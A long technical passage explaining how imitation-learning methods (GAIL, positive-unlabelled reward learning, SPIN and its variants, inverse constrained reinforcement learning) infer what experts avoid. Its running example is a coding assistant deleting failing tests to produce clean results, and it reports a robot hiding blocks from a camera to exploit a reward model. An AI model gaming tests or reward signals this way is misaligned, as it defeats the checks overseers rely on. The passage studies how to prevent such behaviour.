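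The measure that Wang and colleagues prefer is also imperfect, because it averages over every word in the sentence, including the probability of "laugh" after "Tommy". The error is putting an object after "laugh", so the probability of "Mary" at that point would be a more direct measure.

If training raises the probability that a coding assistant repairs faulty code to 90%, the probability that it deletes the failing test instead can't exceed 10%. But if training has only made repair more likely, without making deletion less likely than the other options, the assistant may delete the test when it faces a fault it can't repair. Developers therefore need to measure both the assistant's preference for repair and what it does when repair isn't possible.

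### Scale, data and sentence patterns

The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement, but the studies also used different models, data and sentence patterns. Guo and colleagues tested models up to 600 times larger than those of Wang and colleagues. In one family of models, the correlation between the models' preferences and human preferences for verbs of giving and telling rose from 0.52 at 160 million parameters to 0.78 at 12 billion.

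Larger models don't always match human judgements better. *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules* (Leong and Linzen, 2023) compared four sizes of GPT-2 on passive sentences. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.66 for the smallest model, 0.39 for the next size up and 0.56 for the largest. Models of the smallest size trained on 100 million words did best, at 0.71. These correlations don't show whether the models learned from the absence of some passives in their training data, because a model could match human judgements for other reasons.

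The amount of relevant data may matter more than the size of the model. Wang and colleagues trained their models on text with 99 sentences of the type "made me laugh", while a corpus of trillions of words would contain far more. They acknowledge that a larger corpus might produce verb-specific preemption. They also suggest that models may need information about the situation in which someone speaks. An earlier neural network showed both preemption and entrenchment, but its designers had given it descriptions of each verb's meaning.

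The pattern matters because some competing forms are closer alternatives than others. Wang and colleagues counted every sentence like "Dad made the baby laugh" as a missed opportunity, even if Dad caused the laughter only indirectly. If many of these sentences weren't real missed opportunities, the experiment may underestimate what models learn from those that were.

Misra and Kim (2024) examined the context of a competing form more closely in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*. They took models trained on speech to children and taught them an invented verb with a single sentence, such as "She pilked the ball to mommy". They then measured the probability the models assigned to the verb in the other pattern, as in "She pilked mommy the ball". They varied the first sentence to test which of its features made the models more likely to extend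 the verb to that pattern.

The results depended on whether the order of the two phrases matched their prominence in the conversation, and the phrase directly after the verb had the greater influence. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a form of preemption in which the evidence depends on the details of the competing sentence. This would make sense if a speaker who chose an awkward order seemed to have no better one available. Misra and Kim present their results as predictions about children that researchers still have to test. They first required their models to meet several conditions, including recognising the invented word as a verb and distinguishing familiar verbs that allow both patterns from those that don't.

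### A test for other learners

These experiments mostly test whether models reject what people reject. A learner that rejected everything unfamiliar would also pass, so a better test needs to include a behaviour that is missing from the data but acceptable. For example, most English speakers have never encountered "defenestrate" in the passive but find it acceptable.

A company could construct a case in which acceptable behaviour is missing from its coding assistant's training data. Suppose some of its recordings show experts retiring a feature and deleting the tests for it. The company holds out all of these recordings before training. The training data then has no examples of experts deleting obsolete tests, just as it has none of them deleting failing tests, but the held-out recordings show that experts consider deleting obsolete tests acceptable.

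The company next makes two copies of the remaining recordings. The first copy leaves out 300 sessions in which an expert repaired the code after a test failed, all chosen because deleting the test would also have produced a clean result. The second leaves out 300 sessions of ordinary work on tests, such as adding or renaming them. The company trains several assistants on each copy and measures how often they delete tests in new situations of both kinds. The table gives three invented patterns of results.

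| Situation | Repairs in training data | Selective learning | General avoidance | Repair counts in favour of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing test | Kept | 2% deleted | 2% deleted | 10% deleted |
| Failing test | Removed | 10% deleted | 10% deleted | 2% deleted |
| Obsolete test | Kept | 40% deleted | 5% deleted | 40% deleted |
| Obsolete test | Removed | 40% deleted | 40% deleted | 40% deleted |

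Under selective learning, the recorded repairs make the assistant less likely to delete failing tests but don't change how often it deletes obsolete ones. Under general avoidance, the repairs reduce both kinds of deletion. A company that measured only how often the assistant deleted failing tests would get the same figures in both cases and miss the false negatives. In the last pattern, the recorded repairs make deletion more common, much as "made me laugh" made "laughed me" more probable.

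The failing-test result alone would also be weak evidence of learning from absence, since likelihood training on repairs also discourages acceptable alternatives, such as reporting the failure. The company should measure how often the assistant reports a failure, and include some faults it can't repair. If training on the recorded repairs leads it to report these faults instead of deleting the tests, it has learned more than a preference for repair.

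An experiment like this can miss an effect because it removes too few sessions. If removing 300 sessions makes no difference, the company can remove more, or check whether the same procedure detects a known effect. It should also confirm that an assistant trained on all the remaining recordings can repair ordinary faults and recognise obsolete tests. An assistant that can't recognise an obsolete test may leave it alone for reasons unrelated to the missing examples.

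Most companies would start from a model pretrained on a great deal of text about software testing, and they can't remove what it learned from that text. The comparison would then measure only what the recordings add. To find out how the model acquired its original tendencies, they would have to edit the pretraining data and retrain the model from scratch.

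## Training against the learner's own output

Engineers can correct a model's bad habit without finding out where it came from. They have the model work on the same kinds of task as the experts, then train it to do less of whatever it does more often than the experts do. The expert recordings serve as positive examples and the model's own output as negative ones.

Training against the learner's own output targets errors the learner actually makes. A coding assistant will never produce most of the behaviours missing from its expert data, so nobody has to decide whether those are acceptable. If it deletes failing tests, its output contains examples of deletion, and training can penalise them.

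The error has to appear during practice. If the assistant deletes a failing test in one out of 10,000 sessions, 1,000 practice sessions have a 90% chance of containing no deletions. Once training has removed an error, new output no longer contains examples of it, so the error may return unless the engineers keep some of the old output.

### A classifier that supplies the reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, developed the best-known version of this approach, GAIL. SQIL gives every learner step the same reward of 0, but GAIL trains a classifier to tell the learner's actions from the expert's, so some of the learner's actions can earn more than others. Training repeats three steps:

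1. The learner acts, and the engineers store each situation s and action a.
2. The classifier trains on these actions and the expert's. Its output, D(s, a), estimates the probability that an action came from the expert.
3. The learner uses reinforcement learning to increase its total reward, where each action earns −log(1 − D(s, a)).

The classifier's loss is the average of −log D over the expert's actions plus the average of −log(1 − D) over the learner's, where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert. *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations* (2020) gives the output that minimises this loss as d_E/(d_E + d_L), where d_E and d_L are how often the expert and the learner take that action in that situation. Ho and Ermon instead define D as the probability that the action came from the learner, but the method is the same.

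The table applies this formula to an invented case in which the experts and the assistant face the same failing tests.

| Response | Experts | Assistant | Classifier's output | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the code | 80% | 40% | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| Report the failure | 20% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Delete the test | 0% | 40% | 0 | 0 |

Repairing the code gets the highest reward, so the assistant repairs more often and deletes less, and the reward for repair falls as it does so. When the assistant's behaviour matches the experts', the best the classifier can do is assign 0.5 to every action. Every action then gets a reward of 0.69, and the assistant has no reason to change. Ho and Ermon show that the learner is minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical.

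GAIL was tested on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, controlling a humanoid body, plain imitation never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data tested. Plain imitation needed less data on one task, reaching for a target. GAIL also needed a lot of practice, about as much as training the experts from the true reward had taken.

Ho and Ermon recognised that a finite set of recordings lacks most of what an expert might do, so a learner that matched it exactly would avoid any action missing from it "simply due to lack of data". They therefore penalise differences from the recordings instead of forbidding them. The best classifier for the recordings alone would still output zero for a good repair that no expert used. The repair can earn a reward anyway, because a neural network tends to give similar actions similar outputs. But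 deleting a failing test may also earn a reward if it looks enough like deleting an unused function.

### Good behaviour with a negative label

The classifier treats all of the learner's outputs as negative, including the good ones. If 300 of the learner's 1,000 outputs are good, 30% of the negative labels are wrong, and that share grows as the learner improves.

Wrong labels would do limited harm if the classifier could detect only whether an output was good. The table shows what the best such classifier would do with 1,000 expert examples, all good, and 1,000 learner outputs. A bad output would score zero in every row except the last, which has no bad outputs.

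| Good learner outputs | Wrong negative labels | Reward for a good output | Classifier's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 4.62 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 30% | 1.47 | 0.35 |
| 900 | 90% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Good outputs would always earn more than bad ones, although the difference shrinks. The problem, shown in the last column, is that quality alone separates the learner's outputs from the expert's almost perfectly only early in training. Later, the classifier can reduce its loss only by finding other differences between the learner's good outputs and the expert's. If the expert programmers end every comment with a full stop and the assistant doesn't, the classifier can use that difference. A good repair whose comments lack full stops may then earn as little as deleting a test.

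Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured the damage in a simple simulated world where a learner follows written instructions such as "go to the yellow key". Their classifier judged whole attempts instead of single actions. In one version, they used the simulator's record of which attempts succeeded to remove the learner's successes from the negative examples. The learner never received this record as a reward.

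The table gives success rates with the smallest demonstration sets, which had about 2,000 to 5,500 demonstrations each. The method in the last row doesn't need the simulator's record.

| Training | Go to an object | Pick up an object in a given place | Put one object next to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 67.3% | 65.2% | 26.8% |
| GAIL | 52.3% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
| GAIL with successes removed | 99.5% | 98.2% | 66.7% |
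| GAIL with mismatched instructions | 98.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |

Removing the false negatives nearly doubled the success rate on the first task. With 64 times as many demonstrations, it raised the rate only from 98.7% to 99.7%. With successes removed, the third task reached only 93.1% with an eighth of the full data and 97.4% with all of it. Żołna and colleagues count a task as solved above 99%, so these results don't support their claim that removing successes solved every task with an eighth of the data.

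A company could filter its coding assistant's output in the same way, but only with a reliable test of success. If it counted every session that ended with all tests passing as a success, its negative examples would exclude sessions in which the assistant deleted tests, along with the good repairs.

The method in the last row creates negative examples by pairing each of the learner's attempts with a different instruction, which the attempt almost certainly fails to carry out. For example, a successful walk to the yellow key becomes a failed attempt to reach the red ball. A second classifier learns to distinguish the expert's complete attempts from the same attempts cut short.

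Żołna and colleagues also tried adding a classifier that compared the learner's attempts with the expert's and ignored the instructions, which brought back false negatives. On the third task, with the smallest set, adding this classifier reduced success from 91.4% with mismatched instructions alone to 59.4%. It made little difference with the larger sets.

Mismatched instructions make the negative labels more accurate, but the training no longer focuses on the learner's own errors. Suppose the assistant deletes the test for one fault, and the engineers pair that session with the report of a different fault. The session now deals with the wrong fault, so the classifier can reject it without learning anything about deleting tests.

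### Treating the learner's output as unlabelled

In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) still use the learner's own output, but treat it as an unlabelled mixture of good and bad behaviour instead of labelling it all negative. Exposure models similarly treat an unwatched show as one the viewer either rejected or never came across. Training a classifier from known positives and an unlabelled mixture is called positive-unlabelled learning.

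The method estimates the classifier's loss on bad outputs without identifying any of them. Suppose a share η of the learner's output is good. For a given classifier, three averages matter, each calculated as if every example in the group had the label "bad":

- E_bad is the average loss on the expert's examples.
- M_bad is the average loss on the learner's mixed output.
- F_bad is the average loss on the learner's failures, which nobody can measure directly.

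If the learner's good outputs resemble the expert's, the mixed average is M_bad = η × E_bad + (1 − η) × F_bad. Rearranging gives (1 − η) × F_bad = M_bad − η × E_bad. M_bad and E_bad are measurable, but η must be assumed.

For example, suppose that 30% of the output is good, E_bad is 2.0 and M_bad is 0.67. The good outputs contribute 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.60 to M_bad, which leaves 0.07 for the failures. Failures make up 70% of the output, so their average loss is 0.07 / 0.7 = 0.1. The classifier is therefore identifying failures well, but treating the whole mixture as bad would make its loss on them look nearly seven times as large.

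The complete loss is η × E_good + M_bad − η × E_bad. The first term penalises misjudging good behaviour, and E_good is the average loss on the expert's examples with the label "good".

A large neural network can push this formula's result below zero by memorising the expert's examples. It then rates those examples as almost certainly good, so E_bad rises, perhaps to 5.0, while M_bad stays at 0.67. The estimated loss on failures becomes 0.67 − 0.3 × 5.0 = −0.83, which is impossible for a real loss. Without a limit, training would keep lowering the estimate.

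Xu and Denil therefore use a non-negative estimate that Kiryo and co-authors proposed in 2017. It replaces M_bad − η × E_bad with max(−β, M_bad − η × E_bad), where β is zero or a small tolerance for random variation between batches of data. If M_bad − η × E_bad falls below −β, the next training step raises it again.

They tested this on a simulated walking figure and robot arm, using a classifier that took camera images as input. All the methods did well at walking. When the arm had to lift an object, the original GAIL failed because its classifier could tell the expert's images from the learner's from the start. The corrected method came close to the expert's performance and beat a version of GAIL trained with heavily varied images. When the arm had to stack one block on another, the corrected method did much better than GAIL but didn't match the expert.

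In another test, Xu and Denil gave the classifier an easy but irrelevant clue by changing the shapes of background objects between the expert's scenes and the learner's. The corrected method still did better than GAIL. Training the classifier to treat some of the learner's output as good should make it less likely to rely on a difference that would label all of that output bad.

Xu and Denil also used the correction to decide when to trust a reward model, a program trained on scored examples to predict rewards. One robot learned to hide the blocks from the camera, because the model wrongly predicted a high reward for images in which they were hidden. Xu and Denil trained a classifier to recognise situations like the scored examples, and set the reward to zero everywhere else. In the lifting task, the learner then did about as well as one trained on the true reward. This rule is meant to prevent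 the learner from exploiting the model's errors, but it produces some false negatives because good situations also get zero reward if they are unfamiliar.

The correction assumes that the learner's good outputs resemble the expert's, which is a serious limit. If the experts never report failures, the recordings contain nothing like an assistant's acceptable reports, so the classifier is likely to label them as bad. The method is therefore better suited to false negatives that repeat what the expert did than to cases with several correct answers, where the learner may have found one the expert didn't use.

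### Guessing the share of good behaviour

The value of η sets how much of the learner's output the classifier can treat as good. Suppose 300 of 1,000 outputs are good. If the engineers assume a share of 10%, the calculation allows for only 100 good outputs, and the other 200 good ones still count as failures. If they assume 60%, it allows for 600, so 300 failures can pass as good.

Xu and Denil found both errors when they varied η in the lifting task. With a low value, the classifier tended to label everything a failure, and with a high value it tended to label everything a success. A value of 0.5 gave the best classifier and the best policy. They chose it by trying several values, which required measuring each policy's performance.

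No fixed value of η can be right throughout training, because the share of good output rises as the learner improves. Xu and Denil acknowledge this and suggest a schedule or a running estimate, but kept η constant in their experiments.

Rare errors are especially easy to miss when the estimated share of good outputs is too high. If 10 of an assistant's 1,000 outputs delete tests, overestimating that share by one percentage point could let all ten count as good. The classifier, rather than the formula, determines which outputs benefit, based on their similarity to the expert's examples, which include many acceptable deletions.

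### Self-play fine-tuning

A language model can learn from the difference between its output and the expert's without a separate classifier. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called SPIN, which starts from a model already trained on demonstrations. For each prompt x in the training data, the model writes an answer y′. SPIN then trains the model to favour the human answer y over y′. The new model writes fresh answers for the next round.

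The loss for each pair is

log(1 + exp(−λ × [change(y) − change(y′)])),

where change(y) is the increase in the answer's log probability since the previous round and λ is a positive setting. Suppose λ is 1. At the start of a round, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the human answer twice as likely and the model's own answer half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train language models, uses almost the same loss as SPIN. But DPO needs a person or another model to choose the better answer in each pair, while SPIN always treats the human answer as better.

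SPIN should stop changing the model when its answers have the same distribution as the human ones. Suppose humans and the model both give answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. Pairs with A as the human answer and B as the model's are then as common as the reverse, so their effects on the model cancel. If training favoured A by a difference in change of 1, the loss would be 0.31 on the first kind of pair and 1.31 on the second. The average is 0.81, which is higher than the loss of 0.69 when the model is left unchanged.

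Chen and colleagues prove this result for any decreasing, convex loss, provided the model can represent the human distribution. They also prove that when the model's distribution differs from the human one, some value of λ makes further training worthwhile.

Another of their results shows that an ideal round of SPIN eliminates any answer humans never give. The new probability of an answer is proportional to p_old × (p_human/p_old)^(1/λ), where p_old and p_human are its probabilities under the previous model and the human distribution, so it is zero when p_human is zero. An assistant that reports 30% of failing tests and deletes 20% would stop doing both if its experts always repaired the code, even if reporting was acceptable.

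Chen and colleagues used SPIN to train a version of Mistral-7B on 50,000 prompts. Over four rounds, the model's average score on six standard tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 5.94 to 6.78. The first round added 2.66 points to the average and the second added 1.32. Further ordinary fine-tuning on the same collection of answers added less than one point, so the comparison with the model's own answers seems to have helped. By the second round, the SPIN model had also overtaken one trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had judged.

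One prompt was a question about how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The original model gave exact, probably made-up percentages for cars, bicycles and other transport. The answer in the training data included a statement that current figures were unavailable and a general description of the options. After one round, the model also gave a general description without percentages.

Chen and colleagues describe the training answers as human data, but they also report that the answers come from conversations produced with OpenAI's models. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn more from another model's answers by contrasting them with its own. It doesn't test how well SPIN works with the more varied answers of many human experts.

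### When more rounds stop helping

Wang, Chen and colleagues (*SPACE*, 2025) found that SPIN became unstable when they ran it for five rounds. They started from the base Mistral-7B model, without the earlier fine-tuning, and compared SPIN with their own method, SPACE. The table gives the average over ten tests and the score on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

| | SPIN, average | SPACE, average | SPIN, GSM8K | SPACE, GSM8K |
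|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.42 | 48.42 | 37.68 | 37.68 |
| Round 1 | 48.51 | 50.18 | 38.29 | 41.32 |
| Round 2 | 47.82 | 51.48 | 32.85 | 45.41 |
| Round 3 | 49.33 | 51.83 | 40.26 | 45.55 |
| Round 4 | 48.61 | 52.03 | 34.87 | 45.84 |
| Round 5 | 48.57 | 52.43 | 34.70 | 46.02 |

After five rounds of SPIN, the model was worse at mathematics than before training. With SPACE, it improved in every round on both measures, and its score on an instruction-following test rose from 23.63 to 35.90, compared with 25.73 for SPIN.

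Wang, Chen and colleagues explain the instability with an extreme case. If the model's answer is identical to the human one, the probabilities of both change by the same amount, so every possible model has the same SPIN loss, 0.69. But long answers are rarely identical. Even when the model's distribution matches the human one, most pairs contain two different answers, and the example with A and B shows that the loss then discourages further change. The extreme case alone therefore doesn't explain the decline.

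Their measurements suggest another cause. During the first round of SPIN, the human answers became less likely, and the model's own answers became less likely even faster. This still lowers the loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes.

For example, suppose the log probability of the human answer falls by 5 and that of the model's own answer falls by 20. The human answer is now about 150 times less likely, but SPIN's loss has dropped from 0.69 to almost zero. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which may be worse than both.

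SPACE prevents this by scoring each answer separately. With equal numbers of human and generated answers, its loss is

log(1 + exp(−change(y))) + log(1 + exp(change(y′))).

The first term rises whenever the human answer becomes less likely. In the same example, the total loss increases from 1.39 to 5.01, so training would push the model back. If the two answers are identical, the loss is lowest when their probability doesn't change. Wang, Chen and colleagues prove that once a model reaches the human distribution, it stays there. In their experiments, the human answers became more likely during training.

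Adding more negative examples made little difference in the end. With three generated answers for each human one, the average after the first round was 51.25 instead of 50.18, but after the third round it was 51.83 in both cases. The extra answers also made each round take more than twice as long.

SPACE makes training more stable but doesn't remove the false negatives. Its loss is effectively that of a classifier like GAIL's, with every model answer labelled negative. Training lowers the probability of any answer that the previous model gave more often than humans did, whether or not it is correct.

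### Comparing with the first model's answers

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, propose a different repair from the same research group. Their method, T-SPIN, compares three answers to each prompt: the human answer y, the current model's answer y′, and y₀, an answer that the original model wrote before self-play began. Its loss is

ℓ(α × [log p(y) − log p(y′)]) + β × ℓ(α × [log p(y′) − log p(y₀)]),

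where ℓ(t) can be log(1 + exp(−t)), as in SPIN, and α and β are settings. The first part favours the human answer over the current one. The second favours the current answer over the original one, so it still provides a signal when the current and human answers become alike.

T-SPIN also compares the probabilities themselves, whereas SPIN compares how much they have changed. Suppose the log probability of the human answer rises from −100 to −98, while that of the model's answer falls from −90 to −91. SPIN's loss is now only 0.05 (with λ = 1), although the model's answer is still about 1,100 times as likely as the human one. With α = 1, the first part of T-SPIN's loss is 7.0, so training continues to raise the probability of the human answer relative to the model's. In experiments, Wang, Sun and colleagues found that under SPIN, human answers could have a higher reward than the model's own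 but a lower probability, while under T-SPIN the human answers remained more likely.

They report that T-SPIN improved more steadily than SPIN. With 50,000 demonstrations, T-SPIN did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the full 200,000, and better on some tests.

The third answer adds the assumption that the current model's answers are better than the original model's. Suppose the original model reported a failing test and the current one deletes it. The second part of the loss then favours deletion over reporting. The first part favours the expert's repair over deletion, but it has almost no effect once repair is much more likely than deletion. T-SPIN could therefore strengthen an error that the original model didn't make. Its loss also depends only on differences between answers, so it doesn't rule out all three becoming less likely.

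### How the damage shows

Average test scores can hide a loss of diversity, because most tests need only one good answer to each question. If the recordings happen to lack 18 of the 50 good repairs for a fault, a learner that matched the recordings would lose those 18 repairs and still pass every test. Engineers can detect the loss by collecting many answers to the same problem before and after training and counting the different ones that work.

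Comparing a classifier's scores on the expert examples used in training with its scores on held-out ones shows whether it has learned the experts' style. In Xu and Denil's lifting task, GAIL's classifier kept classifying the training demonstrations as successes but rejected more and more of the held-out ones from the same expert. The corrected classifier accepted both sets throughout. Another check is to change an answer's formatting or wording without changing what it does. If adding full stops to a repair's comments raises its score a lot, the classifier has learned the experts' punctuation.

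SPIN and its successors have no separate classifier to test, but engineers can measure the probability the model assigns to held-out expert answers after each round. If that probability falls while the gap between expert and generated answers grows, the model is becoming less likely to answer as the experts would, even though the loss is improving.

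## Inferring prohibitions from rewards the expert passed up

GAIL and SPIN train a learner to imitate experts without using information about the experts' goal. Engineers often know that goal, at least roughly. A delivery driver wants to arrive soon, and a programmer with a failing test wants every test to pass without spending all day on it. If a shortcut would have served the goal better and the experts never took it, something probably forbids it. Knowing the goal also lets engineers estimate how often a behaviour would occur if it were allowed, which the earlier calculations had to assume.

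*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a cartoon of two bridges. An agent earns more reward the sooner it reaches its destination, and the lower bridge is quicker. A lion sits on that bridge in the real world, but not in the simulator where the agent trains. An expert takes the upper bridge. An agent that knows the reward can infer from this detour that it should avoid the lower bridge, even if it never learns about the lion.

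### Cheaper paths that must break a rule

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turned this idea into a method for robots. The learner knows how paths are scored (by length, for example), how the expert can move, and where each trip starts and ends. If the expert took the best-scoring path allowed, every path with a better score must break some unknown rule, or constraint.

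A path with a higher reward than the expert's provides little information by itself, because any point along it could be the forbidden one. The method therefore also varies small parts of a demonstration and keeps the rest fixed. If a higher-reward path differs from the expert's in only one place, that place must be forbidden.

In one example, the map is a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden region. Each cell is either safe or forbidden, so there are 2^25 (about 34 million) possible regions. Four demonstrations show that 17 cells are safe, which leaves 256 possibilities. Only three remain once the learner also requires every shorter path to cross a forbidden cell. More demonstrations of this kind can't distinguish between those three, because no shorter path goes through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

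Chou and colleagues also prove that the method can identify with certainty only the outer layer of a forbidden region, no deeper than the expert could move in one step. Any path that goes deeper has to cross this layer, so the layer alone is enough to explain why the expert avoided that path. Similarly, if programmers never log in to a live server, their recordings can't show which of its settings they would refuse to change.

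### Finding the most likely constraint

Several constraints usually fit the demonstrations, and Chou and colleagues left it to the user to decide how to rank them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them by how probable they make the demonstrations. Their model also allows for experts who don't always choose the best path. It gives a path ξ with total reward R(ξ) the probability

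P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R(ξ)) over every possible path. Each extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

Suppose a programmer's assumed goal is to get every test to pass quickly, and each half-hour of work subtracts one point. The table shows the model's predicted frequency for each of three responses to a failing test.

| Response | Assumed reward | Expected share | Expected share if deletion is banned |
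|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the test | 0 | 67% | 0% |
| Quick repair | −1 | 24% | 73% |
| Thorough repair | −2 | 9% | 27% |

A constraint C removes the forbidden paths from the sum, which reduces it from Z to Z(C). If N independent demonstrations all obey C, their likelihood is

exp(R(ξ₁)) × ... × exp(R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)^N.

If any demonstration breaks the constraint C, the likelihood is zero. The rewards in the numerator are the same for every constraint, so the most likely constraint is the one that makes the normalizer Z(C) smallest without excluding a demonstration.

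*Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021) writes this sum as Z(C) = Z × (1 − q), where q is the probability that an expert free to ignore the constraint would break it. Adding the constraint therefore multiplies the likelihood of N demonstrations by 1/(1 − q)^N. This is the earlier formula for an absence, which has the same form as the size principle, but q now comes from the assumed goal.

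For example, suppose the engineers have ten demonstrations and a longer list of possible responses, so that the expected share of each is lower.

| Possible constraint | Expected probability removed | Demonstrations that break it | Effect on the likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never delete a failing test | 40% | 0 | Multiplied by about 165 |
| Never reinstall a library | 2% | 0 | Multiplied by about 1.2 |
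| Never change a test file | 55% | 1 | Falls to zero |

The best-supported prohibition is the ban on deleting failing tests. The ban on changing test files would have multiplied the likelihood by about 2,900 if all ten programmers had obeyed it, but one of them broke it by correcting a mistake in a test.

### Stopping before everything is banned

If a constraint can be any set of situations and actions, the expert data is most likely under a constraint that bans everything the experts didn't do. The learner would then repeat only recorded actions, which is one of the two mistakes in Baker's paradox. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only small constraints, each banning one location, one action or one feature of the environment. Their algorithm adds the constraint that most increases the likelihood of the data, recalculates the predicted expert behaviour, and then searches for the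 next constraint.

Choosing one constraint at a time can miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove a limit on the loss. Two constraints chosen this way remove at least 75% as much probability as the best pair, and larger sets remove at least 63% as much as the best set of the same size.

The algorithm stops when another constraint would hardly improve its predictions. It measures improvement by the fall in Kullback-Leibler divergence, which reflects how much the predicted paths differ from the recorded ones. A constraint that removes a share q of the remaining probability reduces this divergence by −ln(1 − q). Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm adds a constraint only if it removes more than about 9.5% of the remaining probability.

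A weakness of this rule is that it doesn't account for the number of demonstrations. A constraint that removes 2% will never pass, even though 1,000 demonstrations that obey it would multiply its odds against no constraint by nearly 600 million. A constraint that removes 10% can pass after a single demonstration, which multiplies those odds by only 1.11. Scobee and Sastry deliberately chose a measure that doesn't grow with the number of demonstrations, but how informative an absence is depends largely on that number. More demonstrations still help in their method, because any demonstration that breaks a false constraint rules it out.

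### Simulated and human paths

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a nine-by-nine grid, where simulated agents travelled from one corner to another and preferred short paths. From 100 demonstrations, it correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden locations. But it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, away from the destination, which agents would hardly ever have done anyway.

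The algorithm inferred more false constraints when the threshold was lower and fewer when it had more demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, it could match the demonstrated paths closely even though many of its constraints were false. A close match is therefore poor evidence that the inferred constraints are real.

In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into cells one foot square and estimated the walkers' preferences from earlier walks through the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle but didn't mark every cell it covered, because the constraints it had already added made visits to the others unlikely. It also marked three cells where there was no obstacle. With a lower threshold, the algorithm could have found the cells it missed, but it might also have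 added more false ones.

### Uncertain results and continuous movement

The original formula treats an expert as choosing a whole path, which makes sense only if the result of every action is certain. On an icy road, a driver can choose a safe action and still slide into danger. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) instead calculates the probability of each action from what the expert knew at that moment, averaging over what might happen next.

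They also replace absolute bans on locations with chance constraints, which limit the probability of entering a location at each step. The algorithm sets each limit as low as it can without excluding an action the experts took. If an expert accepted a 10% risk of sliding into a ditch, the limit for the ditch can't be below 10%.

McPherson and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated demonstrations in which each move had a 10% chance of going in the wrong direction. They report that the algorithm recovered the true constraints in five rounds. However, according to the caption to their results, it missed further constraints outside the area the demonstrations covered. In the sixth round, it chose a wrong location at the edge of that area.

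Stocking and colleagues extended the original method to continuous movement by dividing it into small regions. They tested it on a simulated pendulum with 65 demonstrations and 100 possible forbidden regions. They recommend regions of equal size, because a larger region can account for more of an expert's inefficiency and so tends to look like a more probable constraint. A company that compared "never delete a failing test" with "never change a test file" would have the same problem, because the second rule covers more actions.

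### Learning constraints with a neural network

A list of possible constraints becomes unmanageable when a robot has dozens of continuous measurements. Anwar and colleagues replace it with a neural network that gives each action in each situation a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Training repeats two steps:

1. A learner practises in a simulator and earns as much of the known reward as it can while avoiding whatever the network currently marks as forbidden.
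2. The network raises its scores for the expert's actions and lowers them for the learner's.

If the learner finds a shortcut that the experts never use, the shortcut's score falls, and the learner has to look for another way to earn the reward. An extra term in the training objective favours scores close to 1, so the network forbids as little as possible.

This resembles GAIL, whose classifier also separates expert behaviour from the learner's. The main difference is that the learner here maximises a known reward, so most of the negative examples are high-reward shortcuts. Anwar and colleagues compared their method with a version of GAIL that was also given the reward. In one test, agents were supposed to drive around a track but could earn more reward by stepping back and forth over one square. In two others, simulated robots, whose state was described by up to 113 measurements, had to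 stay out of an area behind the starting point, although moving backwards was easier. Both methods reached expert-level performance.

The methods produced different results when Anwar and colleagues gave the learned constraints to two new robots. One had to move in a circle, and the other was one of the original robots with two legs disabled. Only the constraints from the new method let both robots perform as well as an expert. With the constraints from the GAIL version, the robots never entered the forbidden area, but they earned less than robots trained with no constraints. The GAIL version had banned too much, and counting violations alone would not have revealed these false negatives.

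"Inverse constrained reinforcement learning", first the name of a method, now refers to a field. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as using experts' demonstrations to infer the implicit constraints they follow.

### Learning from safe behaviour alone

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) tries to remove the need for unsafe behaviour. It points out that most methods in this field let a learner explore, which can mean breaking the constraint it is trying to learn. The leading alternative uses a fixed dataset, but some of the data comes from policies that may break the constraint. For a coding assistant, this could mean collecting recordings of people deleting failing tests.

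Zhang and colleagues use only the experts' safe demonstrations. They train a model to predict the result of each action, then use it to generate paths close to the experts' that would have earned more reward. They treat these imagined paths as examples of violations, so nobody has to commit real ones.

A further source of evidence comes from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which describe the best solution to a problem with constraints. Suppose a driver earns more reward at higher speeds but always drives at exactly 100 km/h. If a slightly higher speed would still have earned more, the driver must be at the edge of a constraint. In the simplest case, with r(x) as the reward and the rule written as c(x) ≤ 0, the conditions at the expert's choice are

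r′(x) = λ × c′(x) and λ × c(x) = 0, with λ ≥ 0.
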